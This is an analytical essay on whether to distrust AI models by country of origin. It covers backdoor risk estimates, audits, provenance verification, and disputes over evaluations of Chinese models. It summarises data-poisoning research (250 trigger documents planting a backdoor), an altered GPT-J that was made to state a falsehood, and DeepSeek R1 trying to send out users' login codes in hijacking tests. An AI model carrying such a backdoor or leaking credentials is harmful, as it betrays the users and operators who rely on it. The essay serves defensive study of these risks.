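C becomes worth using once the audit catches just over half of all backdoors. The two success rates from *AuditBench* fall on either side of that point. They measure something a little different, since the agent knew that every model was hiding something. Still, they suggest that real audits are close to the range where a modest improvement would change the decision. Alternatively, the company could limit the model's permissions. If a backdoor could then do no more than $7 million of damage, C would be worth using even after the weaker audit.

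The assumption that an audit never flags a clean model is optimistic. Microsoft's scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still flag none of 13 about once in 18 attempts. If the weaker audit flags 5 percent of clean models, a flag on C would be right only about 11 percent of the time, and a flag on A about 1 percent of the time. A company that published its first flag on a Chinese model would probably be accusing an innocent developer.

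### The same model for four users

The 2 percent figure for C was the chance that the file contained a backdoor somebody would use against this particular company. That chance depends on both the file and how the developer's government regards the user's country. The next table changes only the user and keeps the weaker audit, the harm and the benefit the same. Its starting figures are also invented.

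| User | Chance of a backdoor aimed at this user (Chinese model, American model) | Expected loss after passing the audit (Chinese, American) | Worth using |
|---|---|---|---|
| American defence contractor | 2%, 0.2% | $141,000, $14,000 | American only |
| Brazilian bank | 0.3%, 0.3% | $21,000, $21,000 | Both |
| Indian ministry | 1.5%, 0.7% | $105,000, $49,000 | American only, narrowly |
| Chinese hospital | 0.2%, 2% | $14,000, $141,000 | Chinese only |

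The contractor works for a military that plans for war with China, so Beijing has an obvious reason to want access to it. Brazil has no comparable conflict with China or the United States, and its bank can reasonably choose on price and quality. India and China are rivals with a disputed border, but India has also experienced some American spying. For the Indian ministry, the Chinese model fails by only $5,000, and an audit that caught 34 percent of backdoors would reverse the result. The Chinese hospital's figures are the same as the contractor's with the two countries swapped.

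All four users download identical weights. A trigger that names an American agency endangers the contractor but is close to harmless for the bank. An untargeted flaw, such as a tendency to write insecure code for everyone, could hurt all four, but ordinary tests would be more likely to reveal it. So no model is suspect by origin for every user. A Brazilian regulator that copied an American ban would be acting on a judgement about America's adversaries rather than Brazil's.

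### The priors are guesses

These figures are guesses, because nobody has a record of state-ordered backdoors from which to calculate a starting probability. But a company that refuses to name a figure still assumes one when it decides whether to install C. If the benefit is $100,000 and the possible harm is $10 million, a company that installs C without an audit is acting as though the chance of a backdoor were below 1 percent.

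A more useful question is how wrong the guess would have to be to change the decision. With the audit that catches 30 percent, C is acceptable if the starting chance is below 1.4 percent and unacceptable if it is 2 percent. No intelligence analyst could honestly claim to know which of those two figures is right. With the audit that catches 95 percent, C is acceptable unless the starting chance is above about 17 percent, so the decision depends much less on the guess. A buyer who has only a weak audit should admit that distrusting C is a matter of caution and that a reasonable colleague could disagree.

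### Neglect of domestic models

A company that uses origin to decide which models to distrust may stop examining the others. Sherman warns against assuming, without testing, that American models are useful for defence, and notes that the United States lags many countries in regulating privacy, cybersecurity and AI. American models are already a natural target for foreign saboteurs, and leaving them unexamined would make them more attractive.

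In the example, such neglect would be a mistake. The weaker audit is worth nothing for C, because the company would reject C whether it passed or failed. The same audit is worth about $5,900 for A, because it would sometimes stop the company from installing a backdoored model. So a company with only a weak audit should use it on the model it intends to install, here the American one. The stronger audit is worth more for C, at about $88,000, than for A, at about $19,000. Neglecting domestic models is a misuse of the proxy, but an easy mistake to make, because an audit costs money, while a model's origin can be read from its label for free.

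### No reward for honest conduct

If buyers reject every Chinese model whatever its developer does, the developer gains nothing from publishing its training data or letting outsiders watch its work. Arrow's self-fulfilling belief could then take hold. Chinese developers would have less reason to make their models checkable, and buyers would cite the secrecy as grounds for the ban. Fang and Moro summarise a related 1983 result by Shelly Lundberg and Richard Startz, in which members of a group whose test scores are less reliable invest less in their skills because the market pays them less for any improvement.

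The comparison with workers is imperfect because Moonshot can't gain the protection of courts against Chinese security officials in the way that a worker can acquire a skill. Openness would lower the chance of an undetected backdoor, but it wouldn't change the law that worries buyers. A rule can account for both the openness and the law by setting a higher standard of evidence for developers in some countries and admitting any model that meets it. Developers would then still be rewarded for openness, provided that the standard is achievable.

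A blanket rule is easier to defend for a narrow group of buyers. For some Pentagon systems, the possible harm is so large that no available audit would be enough, so a conditional rule would exclude the same models. A blanket rule there would also do little to reduce Chinese developers' incentive to meet audit conditions, since none of them expects to sell to the Pentagon. A ban covering Airbnb and every other private company in the United States would reduce that incentive much more.

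### From jurisdiction to ethnicity

The most serious moral objection is that suspicion of the Chinese state can become suspicion of Chinese people. At a House hearing on Chinese economic espionage in June 2026, some witnesses and lawmakers argued that broad measures against students, property owners and researchers of Chinese descent, and against private Chinese companies, would undermine American security. John Yang of the civic group Asian Americans Advancing Justice said, "We should use a scalpel, not a sledgehammer" (quoted in Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). The fear has a basis in recent history. In 2022 the Justice Department closed its China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage, after complaints that it had cast suspicion on scientists of Chinese descent.

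According to Quartz, the economist William Spriggs considered the theory of proxies, or "statistical discrimination", an example of how racism enters economic theory, because it treats bigoted beliefs as though they could come from observing real differences between groups. His criticism applies especially strongly to judging AI models by origin. An employer who underrates a group may eventually notice how well its members work, but a buyer who overrates the chance of a Chinese backdoor may never find out, because they would find nothing whether the model was clean or the backdoor was well hidden.

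The argument for distrust withstands this objection only if it is based on what a state can order. An American engineer of Chinese descent in California is not subject to Chinese law, but Chinese officials can give orders to a German engineer at Alibaba's office in Hangzhou. A rule based on jurisdiction would therefore treat the German's work as riskier, and a rule that did the opposite would be based on ethnicity.

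Chinese citizens who work at American laboratories are a harder case, because Chinese law and officials can reach them even there. But refusing someone a job is different from declining to download a file, because a person, unlike a file, has a claim to be judged on conduct. Alibaba's engineers do lose something when foreigners refuse Qwen because of the Chinese government, much as an honest company pays more to borrow when it is based in a country with unreliable courts. Since those engineers may have done nothing wrong, their loss is a reason to keep the refusal no broader than the risk. For staff, a two-person rule for changes to training is fairer than refusing to hire Chinese citizens, since it guards against an engineer under pressure from Beijing and applies to everyone, wherever they were born.

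## What verifying provenance can and cannot establish

Some critics of judging models by nationality say buyers should instead verify a model's provenance, or documented history. For example, a two-person rule for changes to training reassures a buyer only if the developer can show that its staff followed it. Verifying provenance means answering four separate questions, and the methods for answering them range from routine to experimental.

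| Question | Main method | Who must cooperate | State of the method in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this the file the developer released? | Cryptographic signature | The developer or a distributor | Routine at some model repositories |
| Which models does it descend from? | Bill of materials | Every developer in the chain | Formats exist, but companies fill them in themselves |
| What data and training steps produced it? | Proof of training data, or retraining | The developer, who must disclose data, code and saved weights | Proofs tested on models of up to 1 billion parameters; fully open models exist at 70 billion |
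| Did anyone tamper with those steps? | Logs signed by the hardware | The developer and the chipmaker | Suitable chips are on sale; logging a whole training run is still a proposal |

### Signed files

To sign a model, the developer's software computes a hash of each file, a short string that changes completely if even one weight changes. The developer then signs the list of hashes with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature and recompute the hashes. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format in which one signature covers the weights, settings and other files.

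Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's model repository, Kaggle, has adopted the same signing format. Elsewhere, developers rarely sign their models, according to Verma and Patel's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, an analysis from the security company Trend Micro.

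Checking a signature takes little time. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, which a computer could hash in 47 minutes at one gigabyte a second, or faster if several processors share the work. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that this is still too slow for companies that want to check a model at every stage, because each round of fine-tuning or compression produces new files that need a new signature. This isn't a problem for a buyer who checks only once, after downloading.

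Buyers need to know whose signature they are checking. Nvidia illustrates its system with Meta's Llama 3.1, which Nvidia signed. The signature proves that a customer has the file Nvidia published, but the customer must still trust Nvidia to have copied Meta's file faithfully.

A signature also cannot show whether a file was tampered with before it was signed. The sabotaged SolarWinds update of 2020 carried the company's genuine signature because the intruders had altered the software before SolarWinds signed it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) therefore recommends signing a model when training ends and again when the developer publishes it, so that an insider cannot swap the files in between undetected.

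### Bills of materials

A bill of materials lists what went into a product. Verma and Patel write that SPDX 3.0, an existing format for such lists with a section for AI, can record a model's name, version, authors, datasets and software. They propose adding hashes of the weights, the fine-tuning history and the results of tests for hidden triggers.

A truthful bill of materials for Cursor's Composer 2 would have listed Kimi K2.5 as its base model, but companies fill in these documents themselves, so the entries could be false. An investigator can sometimes detect a false entry by comparing the model's weights or outputs with those of another model, but only if someone suspects the right base model.

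The form must also have a separate entry for training text written by other models. Without one, the form for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron models would list Meta's Llama as their base but omit the answers from DeepSeek-R1 used to train them. *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) reports research by Cisco making a similar point, that a country-of-origin label can hide a model's dependence on earlier models and the behaviour it inherited from them.

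### Proofs of training data

A developer could give an auditor its training data, code and the checkpoints saved during training. A dishonest developer could leave out any poisoned documents and invent a training history that ends in the same weights. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to make such a forgery difficult.

Their method begins by taking away most of the developer's freedom to choose random numbers. Training normally starts from random weights and goes through the data in a random order. Choi and colleagues have the developer derive both from a seed

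*s* = *H*(*H*(*d*₁) ∘ *H*(*d*₂) ∘ … ∘ *H*(*dₐ*) ∘ *r*),

where *H* is a hash function, *d*₁ to *dₐ* are the training documents, ∘ joins strings together and *r* is a 32-bit number that the developer picks. Changing one letter of one document gives an unrelated seed, and so an unrelated order.

The auditor then checks whether the checkpoints fit that order. A model predicts a text best just after training on it, so each checkpoint should be unusually good at predicting the documents used just before it was saved. Finally, the auditor repeats a few stretches of the training and compares the resulting weights with the developer's.

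With a 1 percent sample of the data, the memory test requires about 1.3 percent as much computation as the original training, though repeating stretches of training adds to that. The main experiments used GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. The largest model tested was a 1-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open research model, and Kimi K3 is 2,800 times that size.

The tests caught training histories spliced together from two runs, as well as developers who claimed to have used data they had skipped. They are much less reliable at detecting small additions of data. Suppose an auditor can repeat only 10 of 1,000 stretches of training. If the developer secretly added data to half of them, the auditor would miss every altered stretch only about once in 1,000 audits (0.5¹⁰). If the developer altered a single stretch, the auditor would repeat it only 1 percent of the time. A large addition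 would cause a visible jump in the weights that the auditor could use to choose which stretches to repeat, but a modest one would not.

Choi and colleagues say their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. It also does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, because the data doesn't exist before training starts. DeepSeek and other developers of reasoning models rely heavily on this technique.

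Later work made parts of the process more exact but did not extend it to much larger models. In 2024 Srivastava, Arora and Boneh showed that an auditor could reproduce GPT-2's training exactly on a different kind of Nvidia chip if the developer recorded how its own chips had rounded certain numbers. The same year, Abbaszadeh and colleagues built Kaizen, which lets a developer prove mathematically that it carried out each training step correctly, while keeping the data secret. Kaizen took about 15 minutes per step for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. At that speed, the 18,000 steps of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run would take 188 days, even if GPT-2 were no bigger than the classifier.

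### Logs signed by the hardware

Some chips sign a report of the software they are running, using a secret key installed by the manufacturer. Nvidia has offered this feature, called attestation, since its H100 chip. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit proposed that chips used for training occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights they are working on. The developer would later have to produce a training history that accounted for the fingerprints, and an inspector would rerun selected parts of the training to check that history.

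Such logs would make it much harder to alter a model halfway through training without leaving a record, but no leading developer is known to have published one for a full-scale model. The developer also has the hardware in its own building, and attestation is weakest against someone with physical access. In October 2025, researchers mainly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract the attestation keys from current Intel server processors, which let them forge reports.

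Hardware logs also make nationality matter again, because the buyer must trust the chipmaker's keys. An American buyer of a Chinese model trained on Huawei chips would be relying on Huawei. A Chinese buyer of an American model would be relying on Nvidia, whose chips the Chinese internet regulator has already questioned.

### Fully open models

A few developers publish enough for outsiders to repeat the training. In November 2025, the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle released Olmo 3, which has up to 32 billion parameters, and published its data, code and checkpoints. Two months earlier, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, which has up to 70 billion parameters and comes with programs for rebuilding its training data.

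A common rule of thumb puts the computation for training at six operations per parameter per token. Apertus has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, so repeating the run would take

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

That takes about 4.4 million chip-hours, or $9 million, on chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second and rent for $2 an hour. The same calculation for Olmo 3, with roughly 6 trillion tokens, gives about $1.6 million. A government could easily pay either amount, but a company that chose a free model to save money probably wouldn't.

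Repeating part of a run is more practical. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, did this for their own research with a 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia. Pythia's developers had published the code and intermediate checkpoints, so the team could resume training from the halfway point with the original procedure.

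Repeating a model's training and getting exactly the same weights would show that the weights came from the published data. It would not show that the model is free of backdoors, since training again on poisoned documents would reproduce the backdoor. Someone must still search the data for such documents, and a fully open model has the advantage of letting anyone do so.

### When the signer is the suspect

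The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, sorts signed claims into three kinds: that a file is unaltered, that a certain process produced it, and that the model has some property, such as a test score. Every such claim ends with the words "as attested by identity A", so buyers have to decide whether they trust A before they check anything else.

Suppose Alibaba signs a Qwen file and a statement that nobody planted anything in the model's training data. The signature proves that both came from Alibaba, which protects the buyer from impostors. But a buyer who believes that Chinese officials could force Alibaba to plant a backdoor must also believe that they could force it to sign, so the signature does nothing about that danger. American signatures have the same limitation. RSA could have signed every copy of BSafe, and each signature would have been genuine even though the software contained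 the NSA's weakened random-number generator.

The coalition answers that buyers can stop trusting a signer who makes a false claim. That works for false test scores, which other people can check, but works poorly for a backdoor that nobody finds.

Evidence about data and training makes buyers less dependent on the developer's word because others can examine it. If the developer shows the evidence only to an auditor, buyers have to trust the auditor. But they can influence who the auditor is, while they cannot choose which government has power over the developer. An Indian ministry that trusts neither Alibaba nor Meta, for example, could send its own engineers or ask for two auditors from rival countries.

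### Poisoning by outsiders

Knowing a developer's nationality, or even that it is honest, does not establish who influenced its model. Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested how much text an outsider would have to insert into the training data to influence a model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens.

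With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise wrote normally. The attack failed with only 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack. For a model with 13 billion parameters, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

The result has several limitations. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and the team did not test whether a more complex one, such as making an agent leak passwords, needs more examples. They put the documents straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past a developer's filters. They also did not check whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a second experiment, a backdoor that made a Pythia model switch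 from English to German slowly weakened with further training on clean text. The leading Chinese models are also far larger than 13 billion parameters, and nobody has published the same test at that scale.

Still, an attacker who wrote a few hundred web pages could in principle poison both Qwen and Llama without controlling either developer, and an honest developer might not notice. If ordinary documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model in the study was trained on about 155 million documents. An inspector who read 10,000 of those at random would have a 1.6 percent chance of seeing even one of the 250 poisoned documents. An automatic filter could check them all and would probably catch gibberish, but it might miss poison written as ordinary prose or working code.

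People in other countries also openly help make training data. Bot Mutiny notes that the House committees cite a Forbes report that American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year selling training data to Chinese laboratories.

The possibility of poisoning by outsiders makes origin a less informative proxy for risk, but not a worthless one. The earlier example used invented figures of a 2 percent chance of a backdoor in the Chinese model and 0.2 percent in the American one. If those figures cover only backdoors ordered by the developer's own state, and each model also has a 1 percent chance of containing one planted by an outsider, the totals are 1 − (0.98 × 0.99), or about 3 percent, and 1 − (0.998 × 0.99), or about 1.2 percent. The Chinese model is then about two and a half times as likely as the American one to contain a backdoor, down from ten times.

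### Altered copies

Someone can also alter a model after its release. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security edited GPT-J, an American open-weight model, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon but answered most other questions normally. The company then uploaded the altered model to Hugging Face under a name one letter different from that of the real developer, EleutherAI. Knowing that GPT-J was American would not have helped a buyer judge this copy. If EleutherAI had signed the original, a signature check against its key would have shown that the copy was not the original.

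Nobody knows how common altered weights are, because the available counts are mostly of malicious code packaged with a model. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) describes a tool that runs models and monitors their effects on the computer. The tool flagged 23 of 77,974 models from Hugging Face, or about one in 3,400. Verma and Patel cite a similar rate from the security firm JFrog, which found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models. Fedasiuk cites a far higher count from another firm, Protect AI, which found 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models. The gap is probably because some scanners flag files more readily than others. A tool that looks for malicious code would not have flagged Mithril's GPT-J, because that model did not attack the computer it ran on.

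Fedasiuk also describes a weakness that Pillar Security disclosed in July 2025. It let attackers hide instructions in a common type of model file, which accounted for about 1.5 million files. Hugging Face declined to treat it as a security problem, and Fedasiuk concludes that checking a model's integrity is left to the people who download it.

### Certification and disclosure

Several proposals would make companies produce some of this evidence.

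| Proposal | What companies would disclose or prove | Which models it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Fedasiuk's label | Where the base model was trained and where users' data goes | Those behind AI services offered to Americans |
| Fedasiuk's certificate | That the weights pass a standard integrity test | Any that businesses adopt |
| The House committees' provenance standard and AI bill of materials | The underlying model | Those inside other products |
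| The Trump administration's disclosure idea | That the company uses a Chinese model | Chinese models only |
| The European Union's AI Act | A summary of the training data | General-purpose models sold in the EU, whatever their origin |

Fedasiuk compares his certificate to the safety mark that Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing company, gives electrical goods. A test for fire risk can be fairly conclusive, but he concedes that for models "no certification can guarantee the absence of a backdoor", so the certificate would mainly keep out careless or amateur attackers. He also wants repositories such as Hugging Face to document where models came from and scan them for known signs of poisoning.

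The House Committee on Homeland Security and its partner committee recommend a standard that would reveal the base model of a renamed model such as Composer 2, but they do not offer it as a replacement for judging models by their developers' nationality. They also propose banning Chinese models from federal systems, with narrow waivers, and an agency could enforce that ban only if suppliers disclosed which models they use.

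The administration's idea is narrower. According to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report, officials have discussed making companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, hoping to discourage the practice without banning it. Reuters could not tell whether the plan was gaining support. From a notice that Airbnb uses Qwen, customers would learn the developer's nationality but nothing about the version, the data or any testing. A company running a tampered copy of Llama, an American model, would not have to disclose it.

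The European rule comes closest to requiring provenance information from every developer. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training data, even if they release the weights openly. The European Commission's template has developers name any existing model they started from and any models that generated artificial training data. Honest answers would therefore reveal Composer's base model and Nemotron's use of DeepSeek-R1.

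But the rule has gaps. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on these duties only if it uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. Cursor says a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 came from Kimi, so Cursor's own share was three times Kimi's, well over the limit. A company that lightly fine-tuned Qwen would stay below the limit and would not have to publish a summary. The summaries are also far too general to reveal 250 poisoned documents, and developers write them themselves.

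### Would closed American models pass?

Customers of Claude or GPT-6.2 Astra never receive the model file, so they have no signature to check, and the company could change the model between one prompt and the next. Outsiders cannot compare these models' weights with those of other models. Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish their full training data, and outsiders cannot repeat their training. Judged only by what the public can verify, closed American models do worse than Qwen on the first two of the four questions and no better on the other two.

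Their developers can fairly reply that a customer has a contract, a company to sue and courts that will hear the case, though the strength of that reply depends on which country's courts the customer trusts. The developers could also fairly offer to let an auditor examine their records in private, since Choi and colleagues' method requires disclosure only to the auditor. But Alibaba could make the same offer, and a buyer who accepts it from Anthropic should be willing to consider it from Alibaba.

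A buyer who insisted on public evidence for all four questions would reject Claude, Gemini, Qwen and Kimi. Olmo 3 and Apertus would come closest to passing, although neither has a public hardware log of its whole training run. Few companies would accept such a limited choice for demanding work. It may be sensible for an American agency to exempt closed American models from a provenance rule because it trusts American law, but the agency would then be using nationality to decide who has to supply evidence.

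## Who gains from the verdict on Chinese models

A rule based on country of origin that exempted closed American models would help the companies that sell them. Many people who assess Chinese models stand to gain from an alarming result, and many who defend the models stand to gain from a reassuring one.

### Conflicts of interest, motivated reasoning and lying

Conflicts of interest, motivated reasoning and lying are different things. A conflict of interest comes from someone's position. A company that sells protection against insecure code has one when it tests Qwen, because it benefits if the results alarm people, but it can still test scrupulously. Motivated reasoning is the habit of examining unwelcome evidence more strictly than welcome evidence, and so drifting towards the conclusion one wants. Even an official with no money at stake can do this. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued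 in 1990 that people who reason this way still need justifications that look reasonable, which limits how far they can drift. Lying means asserting something one believes to be false.

Motivated reasoning can mislead readers even when every published figure is accurate. Suppose a model writes equally secure code for two customers, and each way of grading the code has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly showing a difference. A tester who tries up to ten ways and stops at the first alarming result will find a false difference about 40 percent of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A tester who wanted reassurance could likewise keep trying grading methods until one failed to show a real difference.

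If a tester gains from a claim, that is a reason to check the claim, but it does not refute it. Suppose a reader thinks a model has a 20 percent chance of having a certain flaw. If a neutral tester would report the flaw 90 percent of the time when it exists and 5 percent of the time when it doesn't, a report raises the reader's estimate to 82 percent. If a tester who gains from finding the flaw would report it 90 percent and 30 percent of the time, a report raises the estimate only to 43 percent. These figures are invented, but they show that a report from a tester with an interest in the result is still evidence. A reader who can rerun the test can largely ignore who paid for it.

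### Who gains from alarm

OpenAI competes with free Chinese models. In March 2025 its head of global affairs, Christopher Lehane (2025), sent the White House proposals for its AI Action Plan. In them, OpenAI warned that the Communist Party could compel DeepSeek "to manipulate its models to cause harm". The Internet Governance Project's *OpenAI's Manifesto* (2025) quotes this passage and calls the company's policies protectionist. OpenAI also wanted America's closest allies to ban Chinese models "that violate user privacy and create security risks", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI calls on US government to ban DeepSeek*.

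Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* points out that OpenAI and Meta both used DeepSeek to justify policies they had sought before it was widely known. OpenAI, for example, argued that America would lose to China unless companies could train on copyrighted material. That is a good reason to read OpenAI's submission sceptically, but its claim about state compulsion is largely right, since a Chinese developer would struggle to refuse a security agency. Its description of DeepSeek as "state-controlled" had much less support, because DeepSeek had not yet raised any outside money.

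Anthropic faced a similar accusation in July 2026, after more than 50 technology companies backed an open letter on open-weight models. eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* (2026) reports that critics thought the company wanted restrictions to protect its closed products. Chief executive Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban" and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), he asked instead for tighter chip controls, a crackdown on large-scale distillation and mandatory safety tests for capable models, open or closed. The chip controls and distillation crackdown would also slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The tests would apply to Anthropic too, so commercial interest alone explains them less well.

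Security companies often sell a remedy for the problem they report. Booz Allen's *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code* recommends that the government ban the tested models from federal and critical infrastructure work, and that companies and the government invest in making American models the global default. A presenter explained in a webinar about the study that the testing system adds runs beyond the planned number when early results suggest a pattern. Extra runs are a good check on a surprising result if the testers analyse them separately, but pooling them with the runs that prompted them will tend to make the difference look too large.

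Hirundo sells the retraining that its study found effective. Luria writes that Qwen's apps for an American contractor were 19 percent more likely to be hackable than those for a Chinese one. The rates were 70 and 59 percent, so "11 percentage points" would have been equally accurate and less alarming. Hirundo also attacked every app that ran, whereas the benchmark's ranking counts only apps that pass a full functional check. Luria discloses this and explains that the stricter rule would have excluded most of this small model's apps. CrowdStrike sells security software, but it judged deliberate sabotage by DeepSeek unlikely, even though the opposite conclusion would have been more likely to frighten customers.

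American officials have openly stated aims beyond measuring models. CAISI has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its duties include looking for backdoors in "adversaries'" systems and ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards. The Just Security proposal to test every model, whatever its origin, also calls on Washington to take "direct action to degrade China's AI developers".

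### Who gains from reassurance

Chinese models can cost up to 50 times less than their rivals, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). At that extreme, a company spending $5 million a year on an American model could pay $100,000 for a Chinese one, and the $4.9 million saved would give its managers a reason to find the risk acceptable. Nvidia benefits when companies host models from any country, because hosting requires chips. Park and Shih, who wrote that nobody knows what is in any language model, invest in start-ups, which can save money by building on free models.

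Academics can have commercial interests too. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) quotes Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who doubts that American restrictions could stop capable models from spreading. Stoica co-founded Databricks, which sells tools for building on such models. His argument is about what happens to a model file after its release, and readers can judge it without knowing about Databricks.

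Chinese state media have the most obvious interest in the verdict. *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI*, a Global Times investigation (Gao and Huang, 2026), quotes researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who call published security tests of Chinese models "a typical tactic for manufacturing a chilling effect". This claim about motive does not show that Qwen's code is secure. But the article also quotes a post by Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, on how officials could discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them: "direct every agency to issue soft law that creates FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt). Anyone can look up the post, so the newspaper's ownership is no reason to ignore it.

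### What a country label does to judgement

Experiments can show whether a country's name changes people's judgement when nothing else differs. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had 403 American adults debate a chatbot for three rounds. Some participants read that the chatbot was DiscoveryAI, from an American company, and others read that it was ZhengheAI, from a Chinese one. Both were OpenAI's GPT-4o, instructed to argue against the participant's opinion on government surveillance or social media.

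Participants moved about 10 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale, and whether it had a Chinese or an American name made no detectable difference. The test was sensitive enough to rule out a gap of more than about 0.28 standard deviations. Before the debate, people who saw the Chinese name rated the chatbot 0.26 standard deviations lower on "human-like trust", which covers integrity and concern for users. This is a small effect, equivalent to a random person who saw the American name giving a higher score than a random person who saw the Chinese name about 57 percent of the time. Trust in the chatbot's competence did not differ.

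A small loss of trust in a developer's intentions may be reasonable, since a state's power over a developer is more relevant to its intentions than to its competence. The label did not make people resist the chatbot's arguments, but an explicit warning may do more. In another experiment, with 2,144 Americans, the most effective message about possible bias in language models reduced ChatGPT's persuasiveness by 28 percent.

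The other evidence on people is thin. Chua and Han (2026), in *How do users respond to AI fact-checkers?*, found that labelling a fact-checker American or Chinese changed how credible people found the news it flagged. The study had only 139 participants, so if they were split evenly, it had a good chance of detecting only effects of about half a standard deviation or more. *The Domestic AI Advantage* (2026) reports four studies in which consumers preferred content from a domestic AI when it concerned their own country, but had no preference when it concerned a foreign one. The participants apparently thought a domestic AI would know more about domestic matters, which is different from hostility to foreign technology. Cheng (2026), in *One Schema, Two Verdicts?*, attributed the same model to the participants' own country, a rival power or an international open-source community. Cheng concludes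 that the attribution affected people's judgements, but the abstract gives no effect sizes.

None of these experiments had security professionals assess the same code or audit report under an American and a Chinese name. That would be the most relevant test of whether labels distort the verdict on Chinese models.

Labels can also affect the language models that researchers use as judges. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 short texts, each under ten descriptions of its author. Crediting a text to "a person from China" lowered agreement in every model. DeepSeek's model had the largest drop, at about 6 points out of 100 overall and 24 points on international politics. On international politics, agreement fell 14 points for Grok 2 and under 3 for OpenAI's o3-mini.

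In one example, DeepSeek's model rated a text supporting Taiwanese independence 85 percent when the author was described as "a person" and zero when the author was described as "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle, so it was applying a political expectation rather than a general dislike of Chinese authors. All four models are now old, but the result suggests that testers who use language models to grade code, as CrowdStrike and Booz Allen did, should first remove the customer's name.

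### The dispute over CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. In NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the comparison an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." CAISI was more modest, stating that the measurements "are known to have methodological limitations" and do not establish any model's general superiority, as quoted in MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*.

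Eric Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, calls the evaluation "a political hit piece". Hartford makes uncensored open models, and says so. His main objections are that CAISI

- found no backdoor or spyware;
- blurred the difference between DeepSeek's online service and downloaded weights;
- left out other open models, such as Llama and Mistral;
- did not test American models for American bias;
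- used private benchmarks that outsiders cannot repeat.

The first objection is correct, although CAISI did not claim to have found a backdoor. The second applies more to the talk of national security than to the tests. Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran the weights itself, so the censorship and weak safeguards it measured would also affect a self-hosted copy. The third is partly wrong, because the American models included OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. But the best-known security comparisons were with American "frontier" models, and testing more open models would have made it clearer whether the weakness was specific to Chinese models or common to open ones. Hartford is right about American bias and private benchmarks.

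He also overstates DeepSeek's openness. He writes that others can recreate its models from scratch, but DeepSeek has not published its training data. He suggests that readers run the weights and watch for network traffic. This test would rule out some data leaks, but it would not detect a backdoor that makes the model write insecure code.

The security gaps are too large for framing to explain. Ticong reports that in one of the hijacking tests, DeepSeek's R1 tried to send out users' two-factor login codes in 37 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent for the American models. Hartford accepts that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak and attributes this to a smaller budget for safety training. Even if that is the cause, a company using the models would still have to deal with the weakness.

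How bad the political result looks depends more on how it is presented. NIST says DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Ticong reports rates of 5 percent in English and 12 percent in Chinese for DeepSeek V3.1 on one set of questions, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models. The difference is real, but "four times" sounds worse than "12 percent instead of 3", and in English the ratio was only about two.

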